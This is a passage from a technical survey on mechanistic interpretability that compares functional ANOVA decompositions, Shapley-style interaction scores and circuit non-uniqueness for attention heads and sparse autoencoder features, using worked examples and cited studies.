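By the usual convention this pair looks redundant, although F simply adds its inputs. The conditional version credits each input with what it predicts about the other, so the pair term has to cancel the double counting. Hoeffding's properties also fail, since the variances of the three terms (2.25, 2.25 and 0.75) sum to 5.25, whereas the variance of F is 3. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (Herren, Hahn and Alcantara, 2026) therefore accepts such coefficients as ANOVA effects only if the analyst computes the averages as if the inputs were independent.

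A score of −1 correctly indicates that, in the data, the two inputs carry overlapping information about the output. It is misleading only as a description of how F combines the inputs.

### Hooker's constraint

Hooker's version keeps the data distribution but instead requires each term to be uncorrelated with every function of any smaller set of its own inputs, a condition called hierarchical orthogonality. The terms for x1 and x2 may still be correlated, because neither set of inputs contains the other, but neither input alone can predict any part of the pair term. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, trace the condition to work by Charles Stone in 1994, which Hooker recast as an optimization problem.

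For F = x1 + x2, the terms are x1, x2 and a pair term of 0. *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur, 2011) describes a procedure for finding the terms when there are two inputs. The analyst estimates the term for x1, subtracts it from the output, estimates the term for x2 from the remainder, and repeats. In this example, the first estimate for x1 is 1.5x1, which includes the double counting. The next estimates are 0.75x2, 1.125x1 and 0.9375x2, and they converge to x1 and x2. The paper also tests a linear function of four inputs that form two correlated pairs, and the estimated interactions are close to zero.

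Since the single-input terms can be correlated, their variances no longer add up to the total variance. Chastaing and colleagues therefore add to each term's variance its covariances with the other terms. In the example, each input gets (1 + 0.5)/3 = 1/2 of the variance and the pair gets none.

The versions also give different results for functions that do contain an interaction. Hiabu and colleagues discuss F = x1 + x2 + 2x1x2. With the same inputs as before, the output at (1, 1) is 4, and the versions divide it as follows.

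| Version | Constant | Each single term | Pair term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline of zero | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Marginal | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Conditional | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Hooker | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every row adds up to 4. The conditional version gives no interaction here, though it gave one for the additive function. The marginal version averages the single-baseline pair term, 2(1 − b1)(1 − b2), over many baselines (b1, b2). The average is 3 rather than 2 because the two baseline values are positively correlated. In Hooker's version the pair term is 2x1x2 − 1 − 0.8(x1² + x2² − 2). The subtracted parts are what a constant and separate functions of x1 and x2 can explain.

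Hiabu and colleagues also prove uniqueness, but under their own constraint, which only the marginal version of the decomposition satisfies. They prefer this version because it matches two common explanation tools: partial dependence plots, which show the average output as one input varies, and a widely used form of Shapley values. But averaging this way means evaluating the function at combinations of inputs that the data may never contain. Hiabu and colleagues acknowledge that, as a result, two models that agree on all realistic inputs can receive different Shapley values. Hooker wanted to avoid depending on such unrealistic combinations. A claim that a functional ANOVA score is unique is therefore incomplete unless it specifies both the distribution and the constraint.

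### When Hooker's decomposition is unique

Even with the distribution and constraint fixed, the decomposition is unique only if the inputs don't depend on each other too strongly. Chastaing and colleagues require that, for every split of the inputs into two groups, the joint density is at least some fixed positive fraction of the product of the two groups' densities. The correlated normal inputs above fail this condition because some combinations of extreme values are too rare.

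Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2023), in *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs*, prove uniqueness under two conditions that do cover the normal example. The first rules out inputs that are exact functions of other inputs. The second limits the remaining dependence, using a matrix of the largest possible correlations between functions of different groups of inputs. The inputs can be vectors, so the theorem could in principle apply to the full output of an attention head. They also note that their terms depend on a choice to build orthogonal spaces of functions, and that another choice could give a different decomposition.

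These theorems show that the terms exist but give no general formula for them. Two papers from 2026 provide formulas. For continuous inputs, Ferrere and colleagues assume that the inputs fill a box on which their joint density stays between two positive constants. For each set S of inputs, they take products of standard polynomials in those inputs and divide by the probability density of those inputs. Every function with finite variance is then a unique weighted sum of these building blocks, and the weighted blocks for S add up to the ANOVA term for S. The analyst can estimate the weights by regression. In tests on six tabular datasets, single-input and pair terms reproduced at least 85% of the variance of each fitted model's output. The main limitation, they say, is that they have not yet worked out how estimation errors affect the terms.

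*Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) covers inputs that take finitely many values. However the inputs depend on each other, its formula gives a decomposition that satisfies Hooker's constraint. The decomposition is unique if every combination of values has positive probability.

The case of two binary inputs shows what the distribution does. At the combination where both inputs are 1, the formula reduces to

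pair term = pair difference × (1/p11) / (1/p00 + 1/p01 + 1/p10 + 1/p11),

where p01, for example, is the probability that the first input is 0 and the second is 1. With independent inputs that are each 1 half the time, the fraction is 1/4, which gives the 0.5 found earlier for heads A and B. If the two inputs agree 90% of the time, and are equally likely to be 0 or 1, the fraction is 0.05 and the pair term falls to 0.1. So for two binary inputs, the distribution can shrink or enlarge an interaction but cannot create one or reverse its sign. This is a real advantage over the conditional version.

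If the inputs always agree, p01 and p10 are zero and the formula breaks down. Ferrere and colleagues point out that the analyst can then attribute the output entirely to either input without changing any predictions on the data. They also tested the function sign(x1 − x2 + 0.5x3) with x3 always equal to x2. Their algorithm considers the inputs in order and skips any that add nothing new, so it left out x3 even though the function uses it. If the two inputs had been numbered the other way round, it would have left out x2.

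Ferrere and colleagues recommend choosing the simplest decomposition in such cases, with as few high-order terms as possible. This sometimes works very well. In a dataset of 8,124 mushrooms, single-input terms reproduced a model's output almost exactly. But for a transformer that classifies poker hands, such terms explained only 0.3% of the variance, as one might expect, because the value of a card depends on the others. Either way, simplicity is an additional criterion that the analyst chooses. They attribute the non-uniqueness to the data, and list the search for a better selection rule as future work.

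### Activations as inputs

To apply Hooker's version to a transformer, an analyst can treat the components' outputs as the function's inputs and use a collection of prompts to determine their distribution. The distribution then reflects how the model is used. The analyst needs more than one prompt because a single prompt gives each component one fixed output, leaving no variation to decompose.

With many prompts, a problem arises because all components compute their outputs from the same text. The embeddings and the outputs of all earlier components completely determine a later head's output. If the analyst includes the embeddings and every component's output as inputs to the decomposition, those inputs have the exact dependence that Il Idrissi and colleagues rule out.

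This ambiguity directly affects interactions. Suppose head 3 writes 1 exactly when heads 1 and 2 both write 1, and the output copies head 3. One decomposition gives head 3 its own term and has no interactions, while another gives head 3 no term and has an interaction between heads 1 and 2. Both satisfy Hooker's constraint and are correct on every prompt.

Including only some of the components may avoid exact dependence, but it does not guarantee the density that the continuous theorem requires. Every combination of outputs in the box would have to occur with reasonable frequency, including combinations in which an S-inhibition head sends a strong signal and the name movers behave as if it were absent. Strictly speaking, there are only finitely many prompts of a given length, so the outputs have no density, and the theorem can apply only to a smoothed approximation. The categorical theorem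 does not help much either, because even if the analyst classifies each of GPT-2 small's heads only as active or inactive, no dataset contains every combination.

Heads with overlapping functions are the hardest case. If two heads detect the same repeated name and are always active together, we cannot tell from observed activations alone whether the later layers compute an AND, compute an OR or ignore one of the heads, because the combined effect on the output is the same. Ablating one head distinguishes these mechanisms by creating a combination that never occurs naturally.

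Including every component also creates a less obvious problem. Once all their outputs are given, the final residual stream is just the sum of those outputs and the embeddings, and GPT-2 converts it to logits by a rescaling and a linear map. Only the rescaling can then produce an interaction in the logit difference. Ablation shows that negative name mover 10.7 depends partly on S-inhibition head 8.6, but here that influence would be part of the statistical dependence between the two inputs and would not appear in their pair term. Pair terms would therefore be the wrong place to look for mechanisms that pass through several layers.

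### Masks as inputs

Researchers can avoid these problems if the inputs are masks that specify whether each component is on or off. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) do this for SAE features in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*. For each prompt, they select the most active features, keep or remove each one at random, and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. If each feature is kept independently with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, every mask has positive probability, so Hoeffding's result applies in full and the decomposition is unique even for a single prompt. Ma and colleagues use it to calculate an additivity residual, the share of the variance that single-feature terms don't explain.

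They prove that a pair's coefficient is p(1 − p) times its average pair difference, averaged over contexts where each other feature is present with probability p. This average is the quantity D(p) from the comparison of interaction indices. At p = 1/2, functional ANOVA therefore provides a statistical reason for choosing the Banzhaf interaction index without relying on 2-efficiency or the recursive axiom.

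The result still depends on p. In the earlier example with heads A, B and C, the pair difference of A and B was 2 without C and 0 with it, so the average is D(p) = 2 − 2p. This is 1 if each head is intact half the time, but only 0.2 if each is intact 90% of the time. The average approaches the Möbius coefficient of 2 as p approaches 0, and the intact model's pair difference of 0 as p approaches 1.

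Even a fixed set of masks allows more than one decomposition. *Do ResNets Route?* (2026) switches the blocks of a residual network on and off, evaluates every mask for each input, and computes the Möbius coefficients. These measure effects relative to the network with every block off, whereas ANOVA terms measure them relative to the average over masks.

Data cannot determine p, because no head is ever missing when the model runs normally. Masks satisfy the conditions for uniqueness, which can fail for activations. But prompts supply the distribution of activations, while the analyst has to choose the distribution of masks, as well as the baseline that replaces a removed component. An experimenter who wants to predict the results of random ablations has a good reason to choose masks that match those ablations, but the same scores are harder to justify as a description of how heads cooperate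 on ordinary text. At p = 1/2, a typical mask removes about 72 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, and fewer than one mask in 100,000 leaves 100 or more intact. Hooker generalized functional ANOVA to keep a function's behaviour in very improbable regions from dominating its description. That concern applies to masks, because almost every mask puts the model in a state that it never enters in normal use.

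## The case that the score is an artifact of the analyst's choices

Shapley's theorem, the theorems about interaction indices and Hoeffding's theorem all take the value function as given. Before any of them applies, the analyst has already chosen the parts, the baseline (which itself has large effects) and the output measure. According to the sceptical view, these choices largely determine the score. They can create an interaction, erase it or reverse its sign, and no axiom about averaging over contexts rules any of them out.

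Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, made this argument about Shapley values for input features. Researchers cite Shapley's uniqueness theorem to justify their scores, but they differ in how they use the model and the training data to set up the underlying game. The results differ so much that Sundararajan and Najmi call the uniqueness result "meaningless". Some set-ups give credit to features that the model never uses. The paper's solution is to fix one set-up, in which absent features take baseline values, and to justify it with its own uniqueness theorem. A sceptic can accept all of these theorems and still object that a different set-up would have had its own theorem and a different score.

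### Redrawing the parts

Suppose a later layer computes h1² + h2² from an activation h with two coordinates. On some prompt, h is (1, 1), so the output is 2. With h set to zero, the output is 0. To score an interaction, the analyst has to choose two parts that add up to h.

| Split of (1, 1) | Output from each part alone | Pair difference |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) + (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 |
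| (0.5, 0.5) + (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = +1 |
| (1.5, 0.5) + (−0.5, 0.5) | 2.5 and 0.5 | 2 − 2.5 − 0.5 = −1 |

Every row uses the same function, activation and baseline, but the parts are independent in one row, synergistic in the next and redundant in the last. Other splits give all the remaining values below +1.

A change of axes can remove an interaction at every activation. Suppose the output is h1 × h2, so the two coordinates interact. The same activations can be measured along the diagonals, with u = (h1 + h2)/√2 and w = (h1 − h2)/√2. The output is then (u² − w²)/2, which is a function of u plus a function of w, so u and w do not interact.

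The three scores in the first example's table do not contradict each other, because they all follow from one rule. For this function, the pair difference of parts a and b is 2(a1b1 + a2b2). Any smooth function has a similar rule, based on its second derivatives between the baseline and the activation. The model determines the rule, and the analyst supplies a and b. The objection then depends on whether anything in the model also determines a and b.

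The architecture largely determines the split into attention heads, because the weights compute each head's output as a separate vector. But if two heads in the same layer attended to the same tokens on every prompt, a programmer could remix their remaining weights so that they divided their combined output differently, without changing the total or anything the model outputs. This could change their interaction score. Exact duplicates of this kind are unlikely in a trained model, so the point is mainly one of principle. A score between heads depends on how the network is built as well as what it computes, which may be what someone studying mechanisms wants. The objection applies more strongly to SAE features, because the model's architecture does not fix them, and rotated features can represent the same activations while interacting differently.

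### Changing the output measure

In an earlier example, two heads each added 2 to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". They did not interact in logits but looked redundant in probability. The apparent redundancy depends on the logit difference set by the other components, which was 0 in the example. With other values, the interaction in probability can be zero or positive.

| Logit difference with neither, one, both | Probability with neither, one, both | Pair difference in probability |
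|---|---|---|
| −4, −2, 0 | 0.02, 0.12, 0.50 | +0.28 |
| −2, 0, 2 | 0.12, 0.50, 0.88 | 0 |
| 0, 2, 4 | 0.50, 0.88, 0.98 | −0.28 |

The curve from logits to probability gets steeper up to a probability of 0.5 and flatter after it. The heads therefore look synergistic on a prompt where the rest of the model strongly favours "John", and redundant on a prompt where the rest of the model is neutral. If the prompts are split evenly between the two types, the average score is zero, which hides both effects.

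A coarser measure distorts the result further. Suppose the analyst records only which name gets the higher logit. Each head adds 2 to the logit difference, regardless of the other. If the difference is −3 without either head, it is −1 with one and 1 with both, so the model prefers "Mary" only when both are intact. The heads then look like an AND pair, with a score of +1. If the difference is −1 without either head, one head is enough to make the model prefer "Mary", so they look like an OR pair, with a score of −1.

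Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, report the same problem for the scores of single features. They explained one model's probability, its log-odds and its accept-or-reject decision, and the explanations disagreed about the signs of feature scores and about which feature mattered most. Kumar and Chandran conclude that a model has no unique Shapley explanation.

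Geneticists face this problem when they test whether a genetic effect depends on a person's environment or sex. In *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, Costantino, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) studied polygenic scores, which add up many small genetic effects, in about 300,000 UK Biobank participants. One score's effect on height differed between men and women with a p-value of 2 × 10⁻²⁹ when height was in centimetres, but the p-value was 0.09 on a logarithmic scale. Men are taller on average, so a variant that raises height by 1% adds more centimetres in men, and the logarithm removes the difference. Across 32 traits, 188 interactions with sex were significant on the usual scale. Of these, 46% lost significance under some power transformation, and 23% under the logarithm alone. But most interactions between sex and the genetics of testosterone remained significant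 on every scale the researchers tried.

### Interactions that survive rescaling

The psychology paper *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, which follows work by Loftus, calls an interaction removable if a nonlinear transformation of the scale can make the two factors additive. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* gives the criterion from measurement theory. If one plots the output against one factor, with a line for each level of the other, an increasing transformation can remove the interaction as long as the lines do not cross.

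The test for two heads is whether the direction of either head's effect on the output (up, down or none) depends on whether the other head is ablated. If it does, the pair difference keeps its sign on every strictly increasing scale. Otherwise, some such scale makes it zero. The direction changes in a true AND pair, because A has no effect without B and a positive effect with it, and it also changes in an OR pair. This limits the sceptic's argument considerably. However, an AND pair found by recording only the preferred name may disappear on a graded scale, because that recording maps many logit differences to the same answer and so is not a strictly increasing transformation.

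The name movers and backup heads of the IOI circuit fail the test because each group raises the logit difference whether or not the other is intact. Their interaction is therefore removable in principle, but it is hard to remove in practice. The pair difference from Gong and colleagues' measurements is −0.72 logits. It becomes about −0.10 if we convert the average logit differences to probabilities, and it is still negative in odds. It reaches zero only if we raise the odds to a power of about 2.2, which nobody has a reason to report. The score's magnitude depends on the scale, but its sign is the same on every scale an analyst is likely to use.

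Another reason to prefer logits when studying mechanisms is that components add their outputs to the residual stream, and the model converts logits to probabilities only at the end. An interaction measured in probabilities may therefore come entirely from that conversion, while one measured in logits must arise before it. Someone who cares how often the model gives a harmful answer would still want the probability, because the conversion is part of that behaviour.

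### A value function that fixes the sign

An analyst can also choose a value function that doesn't measure the output at all. Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, ran models on 500 mathematics problems and recorded which tokens received the most attention from each head. The value of a set of heads is the entropy H of their joint record, a measure of how much the record varies from problem to problem. The score of a pair is then its mutual information,

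I = H(i) + H(j) − H(i, j).

This score can never be negative, whatever the model does. Two heads that always attend to the same tokens get the largest score their entropies allow, even if their effects on the logits are purely additive.

The paper presents this score as the pair's Möbius coefficient, but the sign is wrong for the stated value function. If v is the entropy, the standard formula, which the paper also prints, gives H(i, j) − H(i) − H(j), or −I. The sign changes in the appendix, which derives a value equal to minus the entropy, plus a constant for each head, and then writes the entropy with a plus sign in the next line. If v is minus the entropy, the coefficient is +I, as published.

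Nearly all pairs of heads in the first layer of BERT score 6.215, which is the natural logarithm of 500, the number of examples. Bouchaffra interprets this as uniform redundancy, but 6.215 is also the largest entropy an analyst can estimate from 500 examples. The estimate reaches that maximum whenever every example produces a different record, which is likely here because the record for each head is a whole sequence of token positions. H(i), H(j) and H(i, j) then all equal 6.215, and so does the score, whether or not the heads are redundant.

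The GPT-2 results fit the same explanation. GPT-2's first-layer pair scores range from about 5.4 to 6.2, and head 1 has a lower entropy than the other heads. If head 1's entropy is 5.4 and every other entropy is at the ceiling, the Möbius coefficient of heads 0, 1 and 2 should be −5.4, and the paper reports −5.403. The negative scores of all triples probably reflect the sample size, though the paper treats them as evidence of higher-order redundancy.

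The sign of the pair scores can change which heads get pruned. Bouchaffra ranks heads by their own entropy plus half of their pair scores, and prunes those at the bottom. Removing 20% of GPT-2's heads this way raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38.0 for random pruning, so the ranking has some practical value. But with entropy as the value and the standard formula, the pair scores would lower a head's rank. If the other heads are at the ceiling, head 1 of the first layer would be pruned last instead of first.

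### Many circuits for one behaviour

In the examples so far, the analyst got a different result by changing the question. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, kept the question fixed and tested whether a given behaviour has only one explanation under the field's own criteria. They trained networks small enough to check every candidate explanation.

Méloux and colleagues searched for explanations of a network that computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. They used two methods: finding circuits that reproduced the network's behavior and then interpreting them, and starting with candidate algorithms and then looking for where the network might implement them.

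- Starting from the network, they deleted every possible selection of neurons and connections and kept the circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then labeled each neuron in a circuit with a logic gate that matched its activations. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 valid labelings each, or 45,543 explanations in total.
- Starting from an algorithm, they looked for neurons that could represent its intermediate steps. To test a candidate, they replaced the neurons' activations with those from another input and checked that the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

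When the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. No network had exactly one labeled circuit, and preferring the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

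These results are less damaging for interaction scores than for circuits. A circuit counts as perfect if it gives the right answers with everything else deleted, which is a weak requirement when the task has only four noise-free inputs. Many subsets meet it, but the table that lists the output for every subset is unique. If two circuits with no parts in common each suffice, treating each as a single component gives an OR pair with a negative pair difference, so the interaction score reflects the existence of more than one circuit.

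When an analyst scores interactions inside one circuit with the rest of the model ablated, the scores may depend on the choice of circuit. Another valid circuit would provide different contexts, which could change the scores, as head 8.6's solo gain changed when the set of heads grew.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave pretrained language models two-step questions, such as a riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer is "Scar" and whose intermediate step is "Simba". For each question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons and tested every subset of them by overwriting its neurons with their activations from a simpler question whose answer was the intermediate step. Across three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, overwriting all 12 neurons made the model prefer the intermediate step to the correct answer in 28 of 32 cases. In 17 of those 28, two subsets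 with no neurons in common each had the same effect on their own.

Yet the neurons hardly interacted. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs departed from additivity by more than the threshold, and a scaled sum of single-neuron effects fitted the results well (R² between 0.84 and 0.90). The two findings are compatible because the neurons' effects mostly add up and the preference flips once the total is large enough, so several small groups can each flip it on their own. In support of this, separate subsets worked in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's initial preference was below 4 logits, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was stronger. However, Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the results. Much of the non-uniqueness here comes from applying a yes-or-no test to a graded quantity, as it did for the two additive heads.

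### Different circuits, one computation

Finding two different circuits doesn't show that the model has two mechanisms. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this with a copying task. The model sees five tokens followed by a target, then ten other tokens, then the first five again, and has to output the target. The task was the same in all five conditions, but the tokens came from one of four frequency bands or from a mixture of all four. The researchers extracted three circuits per condition in each of five Pythia models, which ranged from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, for 75 circuits in total.

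The overlap between circuits from different bands, measured as shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit, fell from 0.76 in the smallest model to 0.37 in the largest. Two circuits from the same band overlapped by only 0.01 to 0.03 more, so most of the variation between circuits came from the extraction procedure.

Makou and colleagues then tested whether the differences mattered. They started with the edges common to all five conditions and added those specific to one band. Accuracy on the other bands rose 81% to 97% as much as on the band where the added edges had been found. In the four larger models, edges found in at least three conditions made up at least 99% of the gap between the common edges and the full circuit. When internal activations were swapped between bands in those four models, the output followed the swapped-in activation at least 94% of the time, almost exactly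 as often as for swaps within a band.

To check whether the tests could detect separate mechanisms, the researchers trained small transformers in which a cue determines whether the model copies an answer from the prompt or recalls a memorized one. In six of these models, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recall on MLP layers. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by only 0.21, compared with 0.79 for circuits extracted repeatedly for the same rule, and parts specific to one rule did not help with the other. A second task, subject-verb agreement, gave similar results.

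This is good evidence against treating every structural difference as a different mechanism, but the circuits are not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on common ones, while circuits from common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the circuits for rare words being larger. They also report that pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78% to 93% of examples. This adds little evidence, because the circuits were 88% to 96% accurate and would agree on about 79% to 92% of examples even if their errors were independent.

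They varied the inputs and kept the analysis settings fixed. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) instead varied the settings, in 15,840 combinations on the IOI task, and found that the circuits' successes on individual prompts were almost uncorrelated. So the shared computation may be easier to find when analysts already agree on a method.

The results of Makou and colleagues affect which interactions an analyst would measure, though they did not measure interactions themselves. Of the edges specific to one band, 87% to 93% appeared in only one of three extractions. If an analyst scores only the pairs inside one extracted circuit, many of those pairs will be missing from a second extraction. Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three extractions and keeping only the edges that appear in most of them.

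### What repeating the analysis can detect

Strongly dependent inputs can make a functional ANOVA ambiguous, and they cause the same problem for models fitted to data. In *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) describe simulated data in which variables 1, 5 and 6 directly determine the outcome, apart from noise. A model fitted to variables 1, 3 and 6 predicted almost as well as one fitted to 1, 5 and 6, with a test error of 0.539 against 0.528, because variable 3 nearly determines variable 5. The two models explain the data differently. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving domain experts several such solutions rather than one.

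*When Are Neural Interaction Discoveries Real?* (Kuskova, Zaytsev and Coppedge, 2026) shows that the interactions in a time-series model are ambiguous in this way if the inputs vary in too few independent directions. It proves that the interactions are unique if the inputs fill a region of full dimension and meet several other conditions, including those for Hooker's decomposition. It also proposes two checks. Before fitting the model, an analyst can estimate how many independent directions the inputs cover. Afterwards, the analyst can refit it from a different random start and see whether the same interactions return. Beijing air-quality data passed both checks. Development indicators varied in enough directions, but the interactions changed from one fit to the next. Financial volatility data covered too few directions for the interactions to be recovered.

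For transformers, refitting is a useful test of anything the analyst obtains by training or search, such as SAE features and extracted circuits, but it can't detect the effect of a convention. If two heads' effects add in logits and the analyst measures them in probability, starting from a logit difference of 0, the interaction score will be −0.28 every time.

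## The case for choosing a decomposition by what it predicts

Repeating an analysis shows only that its conventions give stable results. To test whether those conventions are useful, an analyst can fit a decomposition to some ablations and use it to predict others. Suppose two analysts divide the same activation into different parts, and both describe every measured output correctly. One may need only a single number per part to predict new ablations, while the other needs hundreds of interaction terms to predict them equally well. On the view discussed here, both decompositions are valid, but once the analysts have chosen the parts and the test, how many terms each decomposition needs depends on the model.

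### Explanatory pluralism

The philosophical version of this view is explanatory pluralism, which holds that science often needs several models of the same system, each suited to a different aim. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) apply it to neural networks and criticise the assumption that every network has "One True Decomposition". One of their examples is feature splitting, where SAEs find fewer, broader features or more, narrower ones depending on the experimenter's settings. Researchers often treat this as a problem because they expect a single true set of features. Williams and colleagues compare it to biology, where a neuron's firing is one step in a larger mechanism and is itself explained by the opening and closing of ion channels, with neither level more real than the other. They would judge a decomposition by how well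 it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

Pluralism explains why scores for heads and scores for SAE features need not agree. It helps less when two analysts have the same aim, since Méloux and colleagues found incompatible explanations even then. They discuss dropping the demand for uniqueness as long as an explanation predicts the model's behaviour or helps people control it. They note that physicists accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which posit different entities but make identical predictions. They are less hopeful about using simplicity to choose between explanations, and ask why one extra node should rule out an entirely different explanation.

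Simplicity still matters, according to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), because good explanations compress observations by exploiting regularities in them. A list of the 1,024 outputs for ten heads compresses nothing. If a constant and ten single-head numbers reproduce the whole list, then the heads' effects add up, which is a regularity in the model's behaviour. Reducing 1,024 numbers to 11 is much harder to dismiss than saving one node.

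### How much single features leave unexplained

Ma and colleagues measure this kind of regularity for SAE features with their additivity residual, which they extend beyond single-feature terms. The residual of order r, written SAR_r, is the share of variance left after the best approximation with terms for sets of up to r features. For independent masks with probability p, it equals the share that functional ANOVA assigns to larger sets:

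SAR_r is the sum, over all sets B of more than r features, of [p(1 − p)]^|B| × (average ΔB)², divided by the variance of the output.

Here ΔB extends the pair difference to larger sets, and the average is over contexts. In the earlier example with heads A, B and C, suppose each head is intact half the time. The average pair differences are 1, −1 and −1, and the triple's difference is −2. Each of these four sets contributes 1/16 to a total variance of 2.44, so SAR₁ is about 10%. Adding pair terms leaves only the triple's contribution, so SAR₂ is about 2.6%.

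Ma and colleagues also prove that SAR_r bounds the ranking error of the best order-r approximation, where each misranked pair of masks is weighted by the squared difference between the two masks' outputs. A small residual therefore guarantees that the approximation correctly orders most pairs whose outputs differ greatly.

Their main experiments covered six behaviours, including IOI and subject-verb agreement, in each of Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B, for a total of 18 settings. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one layer and token position. They sampled 384 of the 65,536 possible masks, keeping each feature with probability 1/2, then fitted the approximation on 256 masks and tested it on the other 128. Keeping all 16 features gives the original model, because the SAE's reconstruction error also stays in place. As a control, they replaced the model's later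 layers with a linear readout, and the residual was zero to numerical precision. For the six behaviours, the median residual ranged from 1.5% for IOI in Mistral to 8.2% for gendered pronouns in Llama, so single-feature effects explain more than 90% of the variance on a typical prompt.

### Learned features against rotated ones

A small residual might only mean that the later layers respond almost linearly to any change in that part of the activation. To test this, Ma and colleagues used a random rotation to mix the 16 feature contributions into 16 new parts that have the same sum and span the same subspace. They drew eight rotations for each of 100 prompts per setting. The learned features had a lower median residual than the rotated parts in all 18 settings, though the size of the gap varied widely.

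| Setting | Residual, learned features | Residual, rotated parts | Prompts on which learned features beat the median rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, subject-verb agreement | 0.0218 | 0.1196 | 100% |
| Llama, greater-than comparison | 0.0630 | 0.1776 | 100% |
| Llama, IOI | 0.0488 | 0.0785 | 95% |
| Gemma, IOI | 0.0213 | 0.0240 | 66% |
| Mistral, greater-than comparison | 0.0646 | 0.0656 | 54% |

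At p = 1/2, the learned and rotated masks produce activations with the same mean and covariance, because the rotation is orthogonal and preserves the sum of the parts. The rotated masks therefore do not disturb the model more on average, so the gap must come from how the parts divide the activation. This is evidence against the strongest sceptical reading of the splitting example, that any set of parts is as good as any other.

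Random rotations are a weak baseline, so outperforming them does not show that the learned features are the best possible parts. When the output is a quadratic function of the activation, an analyst can remove every pair interaction by splitting the total contribution along the axes of the function's second-derivative matrix, just as diagonal axes removed the interaction from h1 × h2. Some other split may therefore do better than the SAE on a given prompt. But those axes can change from prompt to prompt, while an SAE uses the same directions on every prompt, which makes its result more impressive. A harder test would compare the SAE with other fixed sets of directions.

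Learned features could also leave a smaller residual than random rotations simply because their sizes are more uneven. Suppose the output is h² and one feature supplies the whole of h = 1, while two others supply nothing. Masks can only turn that feature on or off, so the output is 0 or 1 and the residual is 0. One of the allowed rotations divides the same contribution into parts of −1/3, 2/3 and 2/3. Different masks now produce several values of h, the curvature of h² creates interactions between the parts, and the residual rises to 23%. The residual was 0 before the rotation because one part carried the whole contribution, regardless of whether that feature's direction was meaningful in the model. Real SAE features may differ a great deal in size, and a random rotation tends to even out such differences, so some of the measured gap could arise this way. A control set of parts with the same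 sizes as the learned features but different directions would show whether the gap comes from the features' sizes or their directions.

The rotations also keep the number of parts at 16, so they provide little evidence about feature splitting. The number of parts does matter, since in Gemma-3 1B the residual for greater-than comparisons rose from 0.046 with six features to 0.087 with 20.

Researchers often compare SAEs by how accurately they reconstruct activations. Ma and colleagues compared six SAEs for one layer of Gemma-3 1B and looked at sign errors, where the single-feature approximation predicts that a mask will raise the output but the output falls, or the reverse. Across prompts, the rate of sign errors had correlations of 0.27 to 0.43 with the additivity residual and −0.11 to −0.01 with reconstruction error. The SAE with the best reconstruction is therefore not necessarily the one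 whose features combine most predictably.

### What pair terms add

If interactions between features are real regularities, pair terms should improve predictions for masks left out of the fitting. They did in all 18 settings. Average rank fidelity, the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs on the test masks, rose from 0.978 to 0.996. Ma and colleagues also used each approximation to pick the test mask with the highest output. The chosen mask's output fell short of the true best by 2.7% of the output range without pair terms and by 0.5% with them.

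The pair model has 120 more coefficients than the single-feature model, which could by itself improve its ranking of the test masks. To test this, Ma and colleagues replaced the pair terms with 120 randomly chosen triples, and the pair model ranked the masks better than the triple model in every setting. The extra coefficients require enough data, however. With 160 fitting masks instead of 256, pair terms improved the ranking in only nine of the 18 settings.

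Interactions were much larger in an experiment on steering, where researchers add feature directions to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Ma and colleagues took 16 published steering features for Llama-3.1 8B, each at a different layer, and tried 1,024 combinations of them. The value of a combination was the model's accuracy on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with 14 subjects. They used half of the combinations for fitting and half for testing.

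| Approximation | Unexplained variance | Rank fidelity | Weighted ordering error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single features | 0.642 | 0.587 | 0.144 |
| With pairs | 0.389 | 0.779 | 0.061 |

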